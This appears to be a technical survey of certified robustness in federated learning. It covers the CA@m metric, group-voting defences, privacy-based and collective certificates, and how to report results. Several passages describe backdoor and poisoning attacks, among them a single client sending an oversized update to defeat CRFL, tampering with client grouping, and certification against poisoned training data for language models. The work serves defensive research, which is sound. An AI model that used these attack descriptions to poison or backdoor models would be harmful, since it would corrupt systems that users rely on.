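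These values are estimates without a stated confidence level. With a 99% Hoeffding allowance for 100 models, no image could have been certified at m = 3, even at ε = 0.32.

Lowering ε from 0.77 to 0.32 reduced accuracy by less than three percentage points and nearly tripled CA@2. CA@5 is zero in the first two rows because the formula cannot certify robustness to five malicious clients at those values of ε, however good the models are. Under four known attacks with ten malicious clients, accuracy at ε = 0.32 stayed above 82%. The gap between that figure and a CA@10 of zero could mean that the proof is weak or that stronger attacks exist.

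The repeated training also weakens the overall privacy guarantee. The standard rule for combining runs adds their ε values, so 1,000 models at ε = 0.63 have a total ε of 630, which provides no meaningful protection. The robustness certificate remains valid because it depends on the privacy of a single run. As a compromise, Xie and colleagues trained 70 models on CIFAR-10 with a total ε of about 10. They could still certify up to about four clients, but at only 80% confidence.

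### Noise on the model itself

The defence in *CRFL* trains only one model. In each round, the server averages the clients' updates as usual, scales down the model's parameters if their norm exceeds ρ, and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter. After the last round, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model, which vote on each test input. The server bounds the vote shares p_A and p_B of the top two labels with Hoeffding's inequality at α = 0.001, so a unanimous vote gives p_A ≥ 0.941 and p_B ≤ 0.059.

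The proof covers a specific backdoor attack, in which all m attackers attack in the same round and behave honestly in every other round. Each attacker adds a trigger to a fixed share of its training examples and multiplies its update by a fixed factor. The proof also requires a convex loss function, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and the experiments use logistic regression.

The certificate is a radius r, the largest trigger that cannot change the prediction, where size means the Euclidean length of the change to a training example. If the attackers are all alike and later rounds do nothing to undo the damage, the formula reduces to

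r = (σ/(m · L · a)) · √(−½ · ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)).

Here σ is the training noise and L measures how strongly a change to an example can affect training. The number a combines the attacker's weight in the average, scaling factor, number of training steps, learning rate and share of poisoned examples. Doubling the number of attackers halves the radius.

In theory, the radius grows without limit as more honest rounds follow the attack. Each of these rounds divides r² by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. But in the MNIST experiment ρ was more than 200 times σ, which makes this factor indistinguishable from 1. More rounds improved certified accuracy in the experiments but did not increase the largest certified radius. *CRFL* attributes this to numerical problems in computing Φ, although even exact arithmetic would give almost no benefit at these settings.

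The published curves plot certified accuracy against r, with m fixed for each curve. Certified accuracy fell with more attackers, a larger scaling factor or a higher share of poisoned examples. The value of L in these experiments covers only changes to the image, although the simulated attackers also changed the labels.

### The dispute over one malicious client

Cao and colleagues give CRFL a certified accuracy of zero at m = 1. This is correct for arbitrary clients, because a simple attack succeeds. In the last round, one client sends an enormous update pointing towards a model that always predicts "3", which it can do without knowing the other updates. This update dominates the average. The server then shrinks the model to length ρ, but this preserves its direction, and the noise is too small to change many votes.

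The same attack fails against user-level differential privacy because the server clips each update to length at most S before averaging, so an enormous update has no more influence than one of length S. CRFL clips only the average, after the enormous update has already distorted it.

*CRFL* stresses other advantages of its method. It trains one model under the usual federated protocol, while the voting defence needs hundreds of models. Its certificates cover the size of the trigger, the number of poisoned examples and the number of malicious clients. It can also use less noise than differential privacy because it is not designed to hide a client's whole contribution.

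In the voting defence, a client helps train only its own groups' models, which narrows the gap in training compute with CRFL. Each client helps train one model with disjoint groups and about five in the MNIST experiment with random groups. CRFL also has to run 1,000 noisy copies for every prediction. CRFL's certificate could still be useful if clients run software that an attacker cannot alter, so that the attacker can tamper only with the training data, but it does not provide a CA@m against clients that can send any update.

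### When two curves are comparable

Two curves labelled "certified accuracy" can be compared only if they have the same quantity on the horizontal axis and allow the same attacks.

| Certificate | Horizontal axis | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, Cao and colleagues | Malicious clients | Send any update |
| User-level privacy, Xie and colleagues | Malicious clients | Send any update |
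| *CRFL* | Size of the trigger | One backdoor attack in a single round |

The CRFL formula could produce a curve over m if the trigger size were fixed, but the curve would not be directly comparable with one from a voting defense. In the MNIST experiment, which had 20 clients and a trigger of length 0.1, the published settings give an image with a unanimous vote a radius of about 2/m. That image would be certified against 19 malicious clients out of 20, while a vote among 20 disjoint groups can certify against at most ten. CRFL reaches the higher number only because its attackers are so restricted.

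The same problem can arise within one paper. Xie and colleagues also study instance-level privacy, which hides single training examples instead of whole clients. At an ε of about 0.4 on MNIST, the user-level version certified robustness to up to about five malicious clients, and the instance-level version to up to about 12 poisoned examples. The instance-level guarantee is weaker despite its larger number, since one malicious client can easily poison more than 12 examples. Its proof also assumes that malicious clients follow the training protocol, because the clients add the noise themselves in that version.

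Recent work on certified defences still often measures attacks by the number of corrupted examples. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train models on random samples of the training set and add noise to the sampled examples. They then bound the attacker's influence with f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. They set separate limits on the number of corrupted training examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. On a version of MNIST with only ones and sevens, they certified over 45% of test images against a backdoor attack on 2% of the training examples. *RAB*, the earlier defence against backdoors, certified essentially none when the attack corrupted more than 0.5% of the training examples.

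That 2% is a share of examples, not clients, so the result is not a CA@m. The method's advantage comes from the limit on how much each example can change. On MNIST, Rose and Oprea found that raising this limit from 1 to 2 removed nearly all the benefit over sampling without noise. A malicious client has no such limit, and without one, Rose and Oprea's certificate reduces to the bagging certificate of Jia and colleagues. The version of bagging that samples clients instead of examples is the voting defence that Cao, Jia and Gong published in 2021.

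## What published measurements show

Apart from the privacy-based values of Xie and colleagues, published values of CA@m come from votes among group models. The experiments are few and small, and most use MNIST or a closely related dataset.

### First measurements in 2021

Cao and colleagues ran their first experiments on MNIST and on activity data from 30 smartphone users. For MNIST, they simulated 1,000 clients with about 60 training images each. They split the clients into ten blocks, one per digit, and sent each image to its own digit's block with probability q and otherwise to a random other block, so q controlled how uneven the data were. At q = 0.1, all clients hold a similar mix of digits. At the default of q = 0.5, about half of a client's images show its block's digit.

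The server trained a small neural network on each of its 500 random groups for 3,000 rounds of FedAvg. A certificate for m = 20 requires at least 395 of the 500 votes, so the CA@20 of 88% means that on 88% of the test images, at least 79% of the models predicted the right digit.

Certified accuracy fell when q rose to 0.9, but CA@10 was still 83%. About 35% of the groups contain no client from a given digit's block, and each of these groups has only about seven images of that digit to learn from. The other groups number only about 325, but a certificate for m = 10 requires 355 votes, so some of the models trained on about seven images must also have recognised the digit.

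Cao and colleagues also varied the group size. Larger groups raise accuracy at m = 0 but reduce the number of malicious clients the system can certify. On the activity data, the system can certify up to eight malicious clients with groups of two users, but at most four with groups of four, even if the server trains a model on each of the 27,405 possible groups. A larger α raised the curve but weakened the confidence.

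### Five datasets in 2022

Cao and colleagues' *FLCert* extended the tests to the five datasets in the table. The last column gives the largest number of malicious clients that disjoint groups could certify against if every model predicted the same label.

| Dataset | Clients | Groups | Clients per group | Ceiling on m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even (q = 0.1) | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 250 |
| MNIST, uneven (q = 0.5) | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 250 |
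| CIFAR-10, uneven (q = 0.5) | 100 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Smartphone activity | 30 | 15 | 2 | 7 |
| Reddit, next word | 80,000 | 500 | 160 | 250 |

The ceiling is a quarter of all clients on MNIST but only 0.3% on Reddit, where each account is a client. An attacker who could open a few hundred fake accounts would exceed the Reddit ceiling.

FLCert-D with FedAvg reaches a CA@100 of 81% on MNIST, while the 2021 settings could not certify any image beyond m = 60. Most of the difference comes from group size. With two clients per group, each model is trained on only about 120 images, but a malicious client can corrupt only one of the 500 votes. Certifying an image at m = 100 requires the correct label to lead by about 200 votes, for example 350 to 150.

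The 81% probably belongs to the even version of MNIST, because the highest CA@100 that Cao and colleagues report for FLCert-D with 500 groups on the uneven version is 74%.

On both versions of MNIST and on Reddit, FLCert-D had higher certified accuracy at small m, while FLCert-P had higher certified accuracy at large m. On CIFAR-10 and the activity data, FLCert-P sampled too few models to certify anything.

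The aggregation rule used inside the groups made less difference than one might expect. Cao and colleagues compared five rules on uneven MNIST. They used 200 groups because Krum, trimmed mean and the median are not defined for groups of two. FedAvg, trimmed mean and the median gave similar curves. Krum did worse because it keeps only one client's update, which makes the group models less accurate. FLTrust was best at small m, helped by the 100 clean training examples it assumes the server has. The certificate does not account for a rule's own robustness, so accuracy matters more than robustness when choosing a rule here.

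Results on uneven MNIST varied little across the 50 pairs of random seeds. This is plausible with 500 groups, since an unlucky mix of clients in one group affects only one vote.

### The cost to clients

With disjoint groups, each client helps to train only one of the hundreds of models. Cao and colleagues compared FLCert with a single model trained for 1,000 rounds, with the server picking a tenth of the clients each round. An average client takes part in 100 of those rounds. If every FLCert group also trains for 100 rounds with all its members, the average client does the same amount of work under both systems.

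With that equal amount of training, FLCert-D reached a CA@100 of 73% on uneven MNIST, compared with a best of 74% with longer training. The group models converged in fewer than 100 rounds, while the single model needed about 1,000, because each group model fits only a few clients' data. The 2021 experiment required far more training, since an average client belonged to five groups that each trained for 3,000 rounds and so took part in about 15,000 rounds.

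The server and users still need extra storage and computation, since the system has to store 500 models and run all of them for each prediction. Cao and colleagues consider this acceptable because the models can run in parallel and compression can shrink them.

### Accuracy under actual attacks

Cao and colleagues also attacked their own system on uneven MNIST with 200 groups. They tested Krum, trimmed mean, the median and FLTrust with published attacks designed for robust aggregation, and FedAvg with a simpler attack in which a malicious client cancels out all the honest updates so that its group learns nothing. They also ran a backdoor attack.

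A single model generally did as well as FLCert or better when few or no clients were malicious. When more were malicious, FLCert had higher accuracy and fewer successful backdoors. FLTrust was the exception, because it withstood these attacks with or without groups. A server that expects only a few malicious clients and known attacks may therefore lose accuracy by switching to FLCert, though it would gain a proof of robustness.

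These attacks are also weaker than the worst case the certificate covers. A group that learns nothing votes for whatever label its untrained model produces, which is often not the runner-up. The measured accuracy should therefore be higher than CA@m, and the gap does not mean the certificate is loose.

An outside test in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) appears to contradict these results. It found severe damage to FLCert on CIFAR-10 with 10% of clients malicious. But the paper attributes the damage partly to a manipulated global model influencing the groups' models, which cannot happen when the groups train separately, as the certificate assumes.

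### Mixing clients with different data

In August 2026, Nakada and colleagues tested a harder case of uneven data. Their 100 clients fall into five types of 20, and each type holds only two of the ten classes. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, a client might still have a few images of other digits even at q = 0.9.

Hashing works poorly on such data. A group of about five random clients usually lacks one or two types, so only about 13 of the 20 groups have a given digit in their training data. If the other seven all vote for the same wrong label, the lead is six votes, which is enough to certify the prediction at m = 3.

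The alternative, CARVY-FL, tries to put one client of each type in every group. Each client first trains the starting model for one pass over its own data and sends the update to the server. The server compresses each update to 20 numbers and clusters the results with X-means, which also chooses the number of clusters. It then shuffles each cluster and forms each group by taking one client from every cluster that still has any, until all clients are assigned. The number of groups therefore equals the size of the largest cluster, which is 20 if the clustering is right.

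The table shows how far each curve extends on MNIST with 50 training images per client, averaged over ten trials.

| Certified accuracy above | Mixed groups | Hashed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | up to m = 5 | up to m = 2 |
| 60% | up to m = 9 | up to m = 3 |
| 40% | up to m = 9 | up to m = 4 |
| 20% | up to m = 9 | up to m = 5 |

With 20 groups, a prediction can be certified against at most nine malicious clients, except for images of a 0. A CA@9 above 60% means that at least 19 of the 20 models classified most test images correctly, even though each client's training data covered at most two digits.

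Mixing also made the results more stable. The standard deviation over the ten trials was about one percentage point or less for mixed groups, but about ten points at m = 4 for hashed groups. Nakada and colleagues cite *FLCert* for the claim that hashing is unstable on uneven data, although the 50 runs in that paper varied little. The two findings are compatible because *FLCert* had 500 groups and moderately uneven data, while here each of the 20 votes counts for much more and a group may have no training examples of several digits.

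On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images in ten classes, mixed groups tolerated up to about twice as many malicious clients as hashed groups. But the clustering failed in one of ten trials with 50 images per client and in one of ten with 500. When it failed, X-means merged clients of different types and the server formed 25 groups, which averaged four clients each, too few to cover five types.

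In these two settings, the standard deviation for mixed groups peaked at 15.0 and 13.3 points, compared with 8.5 and 9.0 for hashing. If the other nine trials agreed closely, a standard deviation of 15 points implies that the failed trial was roughly 50 points lower at that value of m. Nakada and colleagues found that mixed groups still beat hashed ones in the failed trials, but a server that trains its system only once gets the result of a single trial, which can be far below the average.

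### The number of groups

The table lists some of the areas that Nakada and colleagues measured under the certified accuracy curves with 500 images per client. The area is larger when certified accuracy is higher or extends to more malicious clients.

| Groups | MNIST, mixed | MNIST, hashed | Fashion-MNIST, mixed | Fashion-MNIST, hashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 230 | 221 | 189 | 167 |
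| 10 | 419 | 335 | 341 | 255 |
| 20 | 853 | 413 | 686 | 301 |
| 25 | 706 | 372 | 550 | 276 |
| 50 | 220 | 245 | 116 | 207 |
| 100 | 21 | 19 | 17 | 18 |

Accuracy with mixed groups peaks sharply at 20 groups because there are 20 clients of each type. Up to that number, every group can have one client of each type. With 25 groups, at least five have no examples of a given class, and with 50 groups, at least 30 have none. Hashing then does better than mixing, perhaps because it makes groups of unequal size and the larger ones still cover many classes.

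The number of groups matters less when clients are grouped by hashing. On MNIST the area stays between 374 and 413 as the number of groups goes from 12 to 22, and with only six trials per setting, some of that variation may be noise. The sharp peak for mixed groups also depends on an unusually simple design, in which all client types are equally common and share no classes. If one type had 60 clients and another had five, dealing from the clusters would produce 60 groups, most of them without the rare type. Nakada and colleagues leave other kinds of uneven data to future work.

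Another experiment used a backdoor attack in which malicious clients scale up their updates to take over their groups. Compared with hashing, mixed groups lowered the attack success rate on MNIST by about 15% at m = 6 and about 50% at m = 8. Mixed groups sometimes did worse at m = 10 and 11, but the test put them at a disadvantage because it spread the attackers across as many mixed groups as possible, while hashing assigned attackers to groups at random.

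### Can an attacker change the groups?

Nakada and colleagues concede that a false update could affect the grouping, because the server forms the mixed groups from updates that clients send. They also point out that certified accuracy covers every placement of the attackers, but that this is not enough if honest clients can change groups too.

The following argument is based on the published algorithm, not on a demonstrated attack. Suppose a client that holds zeros and ones sends an update that looks like training on twos and threes. The clusters then have 19, 21, 20, 20 and 20 members instead of 20 each, so the server forms 21 groups. Even with a fixed seed, the shuffle changes because it now runs on lists of different lengths, and honest clients throughout the system can end up in new groups. One malicious client may therefore alter the training of nearly all the models, while the margin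 rule accounts for only one.

Even if every honest client stayed in place, the rule would overstate certified accuracy. A malicious client that moves from group A to group B changes both, since A now trains without it and B trains with it. It could switch two votes from the right label to the runner-up, narrowing the lead by four instead of two. The valid certified accuracy at m would then be the published value at 2m. On MNIST with 50 images per client, mixed groups would lose most of their advantage over hashing. They would stay above 80% up to m = 2 and above 60% up to m = 4, compared with m = 2 and m = 3 for hashing.

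The practical danger is harder to judge. Results on MNIST varied little over ten trials, which shows that a random reshuffle does little harm there if the new groups still mix all five types. The Fashion-MNIST failures, which occurred without any attacker, suggest what can happen when the groups don't mix all five. An attacker who could cause such a failure deliberately might do more damage through the grouping than through training.

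To cover attacks on the grouping, the server would have to group clients by something they cannot change, or prove a limit on how many groups one false update can affect.

### From labels to actions

Fang and colleagues extended group voting to federated reinforcement learning in 2025. The participants, called agents, jointly train a policy that chooses an action in each situation, or state, to earn a high total reward. Each hashed group of agents trains its own policy. When there are only a few possible actions, such as pushing a cart left or right, the policies vote on which to take. The certificate for one state uses the same formula as the certificate for one image, with actions in place of labels.

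When actions are continuous, such as the strength of a push, the server uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the groups' actions. With N groups and m malicious agents, where m is less than N/2, an attack can move the combined action by at most

2w(N − m)/(N − 2m)

where w is the largest distance between any group's action and the combined action before the attack. With five groups, the limit is about 2.7w for one malicious agent and 6w for two. Close agreement among the groups therefore gives a tight bound.

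Fang and colleagues tested the system on three simulated control tasks and reported the average reward over ten runs, not a certified share of states. In Cart Pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, their new attack cut the reward of a single policy from 500 to 101.4, even though the policy was trained with an aggregation rule built for federated reinforcement learning. When five groups each used the same rule, the reward stayed at 500.

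The certificate cannot explain that success. Nine of the 30 agents were malicious, but a vote among five groups can certify robustness against at most two. If placed at random, the nine would almost certainly end up in three or more of the groups. Much of the robustness must have come from the robust rules used inside the groups. FedAvg remained vulnerable even with voting, which supports this.

A measure like CA@m would also be harder to interpret here because, unlike separate test images, each action affects which states come next. If an attack changes one action, the policy may reach states that the honest run never visited and that have no computed certificate.

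### Larger models and datasets

No published measurement of CA@m from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover a large language model or a large image dataset such as ImageNet. The hardest image task measured with group voting is still CIFAR-10, in a 2022 experiment that used a network of about 270,000 parameters. Work on larger problems reports quantities other than CA@m.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-100 with 200 clients. With 40% of the clients malicious, its method kept about 38% accuracy under one attack, while some other defences fell to about 1%, the accuracy of random guessing among 100 classes. The paper tests five attacks, so its figures are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. For language models, *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise malicious updates and tests it with several proportions of malicious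 clients. The classifier transfers poorly from one language model to another and may become less reliable as training proceeds.

Certified results at a larger scale exist for poisoned examples. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) adapts large pretrained models to new image classes from a few examples. On Tiered-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, its certified accuracy is 92% against three poisoned examples, and one variant reaches 48% against seven. These figures count examples, not clients. Small datasets remain common even for poisoned examples. For example, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* still used MNIST and CIFAR-10 in May 2026.

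Certified accuracy could be measured on language models without storing a full model for every group. *Safe-FedLLM* studies clients that train with LoRA, which leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. The groups could share one public model that no client can alter, and each group could train its own additional parameters. Each prediction would still require running the model once for every group, and the task would need a fixed set of answers to vote on, such as the possible next words in the Reddit experiment.

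## What a reported value guarantees and how to report it

CA@m can understate worst-case accuracy because it is computed for an attacker with more freedom than a real one has. But accuracy can fall below the reported value if the attacker corrupts more than m clients or does something other than corrupt clients.

### One attack for the whole test set

CA@m in effect lets the attacker choose a different set of clients for each test example, but a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. The smallest case where this matters has three disjoint groups, two labels and three test examples, with a different pair of groups correct on each example.

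| Test example | Group A | Group B | Group C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | 2 to 1 |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | 2 to 1 |

The vote is right on all three examples, so CA@0 is 100%. But each vote is 2 to 1, and one malicious client in either of the two correct groups could reverse it. So m* is 0 for all three examples, and CA@1 is 0%.

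No single client can reverse all three votes, though. A malicious client in group A can reverse the votes on examples 1 and 3, but not on example 2, where group A was already wrong and B and C still outvote it. A malicious client in B or C also leaves one example correct. Worst-case accuracy with one malicious client is therefore 1/3.

The relevant figure depends on the attacker's aim. If the attacker wants a hospital's system to misread one patient's scan, the certificate for that scan is the relevant guarantee, because the attacker needs to reverse only that prediction. If the aim is to cause as many mistakes as possible, the relevant figure is 1/3.

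### Collective certificates

Chen and colleagues showed how to compute the second figure for votes among models trained on parts of a dataset. They call the result a collective certificate. The method carries over directly to disjoint groups of clients. Let a_g equal 1 if the attacker controls a client in group g and 0 if not. A solver looks for the values that reverse the most correct predictions, subject to

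a_1 + a_2 + … + a_N ≤ m.

A correct prediction y counts as reversed if, for some rival label z,

n_y − (attacked groups that voted for y) < n_z + (attacked groups that did not vote for z),

or if the two sides are equal and z wins ties. If the attacker can reverse at most D predictions, accuracy under attack is at least the number of correct predictions minus D, divided by d. In the example with three groups, D is 2.

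Nobody can prove a higher value from the votes alone, because the solution is an attack that would succeed if the attacker could dictate the output of every group it enters. Chen and colleagues also call this quantity "certified accuracy", so readers need to check which version a paper reports.

The next table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with 50 models. The attacker's budget is the share of the models it can corrupt.

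| Attacker's budget | Certified one example at a time | Certified collectively |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.05% | 64.90% |
| 10% | 58.64% | 61.47% |
| 15% | 51.86% | 55.53% |
| 20% | 47.05% | 51.13% |
| 25% | 38.84% | 43.41% |

The gain rises from about 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points, but it falls from 27% to 15% of the correct predictions that the ordinary count treats as lost. Chen and colleagues explain that a stronger attacker has many more combinations to choose from, and one of them will probably reverse most of the vulnerable predictions at once. On bank marketing records with 20 models, the gain was less than one point at every budget.

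Computing the certificate requires no extra training, because the server already has the votes, but it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Solving it for the bank data took less than 100 seconds. On CIFAR-10 the solver could not finish within the limit of two seconds per prediction, so Chen and colleagues split the test set into batches, found the worst attack on each batch and added up the losses. This lets the attacker choose again for every batch, so the result is still a valid lower bound. Batches of one example give ordinary CA@m, and larger batches give tighter bounds but take exponentially longer to solve.

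Some published federated experiments are small enough to solve exactly. The CIFAR-10 experiment of Cao and colleagues and the main experiments of Nakada and colleagues use 20 groups. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of these groups and 184,756 ways to choose ten, so a computer could try them all. With 500 groups and m = 100, there are about 10^107 combinations, and batches would be necessary.

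The gain should be largest when different groups are right on different examples. This is true of the hashed groups in Nakada and colleagues' experiments, where only about 13 of the 20 groups have training images of any given digit. If an attacker picks groups without a particular digit in mind, about a third of them will have no training images of that digit, so attacking those groups is wasted when the model classifies it. Nakada and colleagues report only the ordinary, per-example values, which may understate how well hashing does.

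### Later work on collective certificates

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* also offers a collective version of its certificate. Two papers from 2024 apply collective certification to models that classify the nodes of a graph. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* restricts the attacker to one set of altered training labels for all test nodes. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* replaces an NP-hard problem with an efficiently solvable linear program. The program may overestimate the damage, so its bound is valid but looser. A server with hundreds of groups could do the same by allowing a_g to be a fraction.

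Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapted the method of Chen and colleagues to language models. They trained 20 copies of a model on separate parts of a dataset and had them vote on each token (a word or part of a word). For Gemma2-2B and five altered training examples, the share of prompts with a certified first token rose from 45.2% to 54.4% when they certified prompts collectively in batches of 100. Adding a run-off to the vote raised the share to 90.6%, even with prompts certified individually. If run-offs help federated voting as much, it may be better to improve the voting rule before adding collective certification.

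Both kinds of certificate also assume that one corrupted input is enough to control a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops this assumption. It takes the smallest number of altered labels needed to move each model's vote to each class and combines these numbers in an integer program. This could help in federated learning only if the groups used aggregation rules that, unlike FedAvg, provably withstand a malicious client.

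A collective certificate doesn't identify which predictions are safe. In the example with three groups, one of the three answers will survive, but which one depends on the attacker. A user who relies on a particular answer needs a certificate for that answer, so a collective value should be reported alongside CA@m, not in place of it.

### Threats outside the number

CA@m covers attacks by clients during training, but not attacks that alter the input at test time. Every group model receives the same altered image, so a small change may mislead many of them at once even if no client is malicious. Ghitu and Wicker list such attacks among the threats their own certificates do not cover.

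The server also has to be honest, as Nakada and colleagues state in their problem setting. It forms the groups, trains the models and counts the votes, so someone who controls it can return any label. This matters most when the assumed attacker controls many clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that an attacker with more than 10% of the clients is most plausibly an insider at the app's developer, who could probably control the server too. A high CA@m with m above 10% of the clients offers little protection against such an insider.

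A shift in the kind of inputs can change a system's CA@m without invalidating its certificates for individual inputs. Suppose a system that learned to read digits from adults' handwriting starts to receive children's. The server can still certify that m clients cannot change its answer to a new image. But more answers may be wrong, and fewer may have majorities clear enough to certify, so the CA@m from the old test set no longer describes the system.

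Finally, m counts accounts, so one person who registers 300 accounts counts as 300 malicious clients. Researchers call this a Sybil attack. Hashing user IDs doesn't limit how many accounts a person can register, so the certificate's usefulness depends on how well the server keeps fake accounts out.

### When the evaluation run may be corrupted

Researchers compute CA@m from a simulation where they know every client is honest. A company that trains on real phones doesn't know this, and some of its clients may have been malicious when it counted the votes.

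The certificate is still informative, because it also covers changing malicious clients back into honest ones. Suppose 20 group models vote 13 to 7 for a label that wins ties, which gives an m* of 3. No change to three clients can alter the result, so if at most three clients were malicious, honest training would have given the same label. Ghitu and Wicker make the same point about voting among models trained on parts of a dataset, where the certificate does not require clean training data.

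Computing m* for each input is useful against backdoors that the server doesn't know about and so cannot test for. If an input contains an unknown trigger and its vote has an m* of 3, three or fewer malicious clients cannot have changed the answer.

Reported accuracy values are harder to interpret. Malicious clients could behave well during the evaluation and attack when the server next trains its models. They could also attack during the evaluation to make the defence look useless. If b clients were malicious in the evaluation run, they may have raised or lowered the certified level of any example by up to b. For disjoint groups this gives

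observed CA@(m + b) ≤ honest CA@m ≤ observed CA@(m − b),

where the upper limit requires m to be at least b. For example, if a company observes a CA@10 of 80% and believes that at most three clients were malicious, it can claim a CA@7 of at least 80% for honest clients.

All of this assumes that the test labels are correct. If a real server took its test data from the clients' recordings, as in the smartphone experiment, malicious clients would supply some of the labels it uses to compute certified accuracy.

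### Which m to report

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared research on poisoning with federated learning as companies use it. In papers on attacks and defences, 20% to 50% of clients are usually malicious. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. They consider at most 0.1% realistic for attackers who only tamper with training data, and at most 0.01% for attackers who break into devices to send arbitrary updates. These limits are judgements based on surveys and discussions with practitioners, not counts of real attacks.

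The following table converts several shares into numbers of clients.

| Clients (n) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | under 1 | under 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | under 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 80,000 | 8 | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |

With 500 disjoint groups, the ceiling of 250 malicious clients covers both realistic shares for the Reddit data, which has 80,000 clients, but neither share for a billion phones. Certifying robustness when even 0.01% of those phones are malicious would take at least 200,000 groups, so for systems of this size, that share is far beyond what published experiments could certify. With only 500 groups, each would contain about 200 malicious clients on average.

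In small systems, m = 1 is often the most useful value. When a few dozen hospitals or banks train a model together, contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. Shejwalkar and colleagues think arbitrary updates are an unlikely threat in this setting, but it is plausible that a single hospital could be compromised.

Their limits also leave out fake accounts, because they assume that a company will block these before it uses federated learning. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, treat fake clients separately from compromised ones. Attackers who take over real devices usually control less than 1% of the clients, while attackers who create fake ones may control more than 10%. Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri have protections against mass registration, but services built on less secure platforms may not. Devices such as security cameras and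 routers fall between the two cases, because an attacker can rent access to ones that are already infected. The choice of m should therefore start from how clients register and what a new account costs.

Other estimates of a realistic share of malicious clients differ widely. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) treats poisoned data on up to 5% of clients as practical, which is 50 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for the same kind of attack. Since no single share suits every system, an evaluator should choose m before looking at the curve and explain the choice.

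Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object to experiments in which a fixed number of attackers take part in every round. They calculate that if a server picks ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control at least 71 to have four or more in a round with 99% probability. This is a good reason to doubt some attack results, but it does not justify a smaller m. For a certificate, m has to include every client that is malicious at any time during training, even if few ever take part in the same round.

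Shejwalkar and colleagues also question whether companies need certified defences. In their tests, simple defences such as limiting the length of each update kept the loss of accuracy below 1% in most settings, even with 1% of clients malicious. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, a certified voting ensemble reached 74.2% accuracy without an attack, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. That is a lot of accuracy to give up if only the known attacks matter. But these tests, like all attack experiments, give only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. They also overstate the safety of plain averaging by calling it highly robust. With only 0.01% of clients sending malicious updates, its accuracy on a set of handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 73.4%.

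Companies have so far mostly chosen simpler methods. Chen, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and found that three offered robust aggregation rules such as Krum. The survey lists no certified defence for any of them.

### The curve and its summaries

A single number makes it easier to rank many systems, and the most common choice is the area under the curve. This area is the sum of CA@1, CA@2 and so on, which equals the average certified security level over the test set, with wrong answers counted as zero. For the ten invented examples used to define CA@m, the values from m = 1 to m = 4 add up to 150%, or 1.5 malicious clients per example. Joining the points with straight lines, as Nakada and colleagues do in their figures, adds half of CA@0 to the area.

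The average can hide important differences between systems. Suppose two systems both have a CA@0 of 90%. System A stays at 90% up to m = 5 and then drops to zero. System B drops to 45% at m = 1 and stays there up to m = 10. Their areas are equal, but an operator who expects three malicious clients should choose A, while one who expects eight gets no guarantee from A. The area also includes certified accuracy at values of m that no realistic attacker would reach.

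Another summary is the largest m at which CA@m exceeds 50%, which is easy to explain and close to a median certified level. It is 5 for system A and 0 for system B. However, small differences near the threshold can change it a lot. A curve that stays at 51% up to m = 30 gives a value of 30, while one that stays at 49% from m = 1 onwards gives 0. Nakada and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting the largest m for four thresholds from 80% to 20%.

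The full curve avoids these problems and fits in a short table. For poisoned data, where the attacker faces several limits at once, Rose and Oprea object to reporting robustness as a single radius, because loosening one limit can reduce the protection against another. They instead study the whole region of combinations that a certificate covers. CA@m has only one limit, the number of malicious clients, so the curve already describes the whole region. A defence that also allowed for altered test inputs would need a two-dimensional table.

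An evaluator can use a summary to compare many settings, such as different numbers of groups, and then publish the curves of the best few. For a decision about a real system, CA@m at the expected m is more useful than either summary.

### What to report

A reader can check and compare a CA@m curve if the evaluator gives the following details with it.

- The number of clients n, what counts as a client, and each m as both a number and a share of n.
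- The number of models N and the group size k. If hashing makes the groups unequal, give the smallest and largest sizes.
- The number of test examples d, where they come from, and whether they carry a trigger. A sampling error for CA@m belongs here too.
- The error probability α, and whether it covers all d certificates simultaneously or each one separately. For exact certificates, state that there is no error probability.
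- The share of abstentions, and the accuracy of the vote without abstention.
- The rule that assigns clients to groups, including any information from clients that it uses.
- The random seeds for grouping and training, the number of repeated runs, and how much the results varied.
- Whether every client was honest in the run that produced the votes, and whether the certificates describe the deployed models or the vote among all possible groups.
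- Whether the values are per-example or collective. For collective values, give the batch size and the time limit.
- The training cost, as the number of rounds in which an average client takes part, and the number of models the server must run for each prediction.
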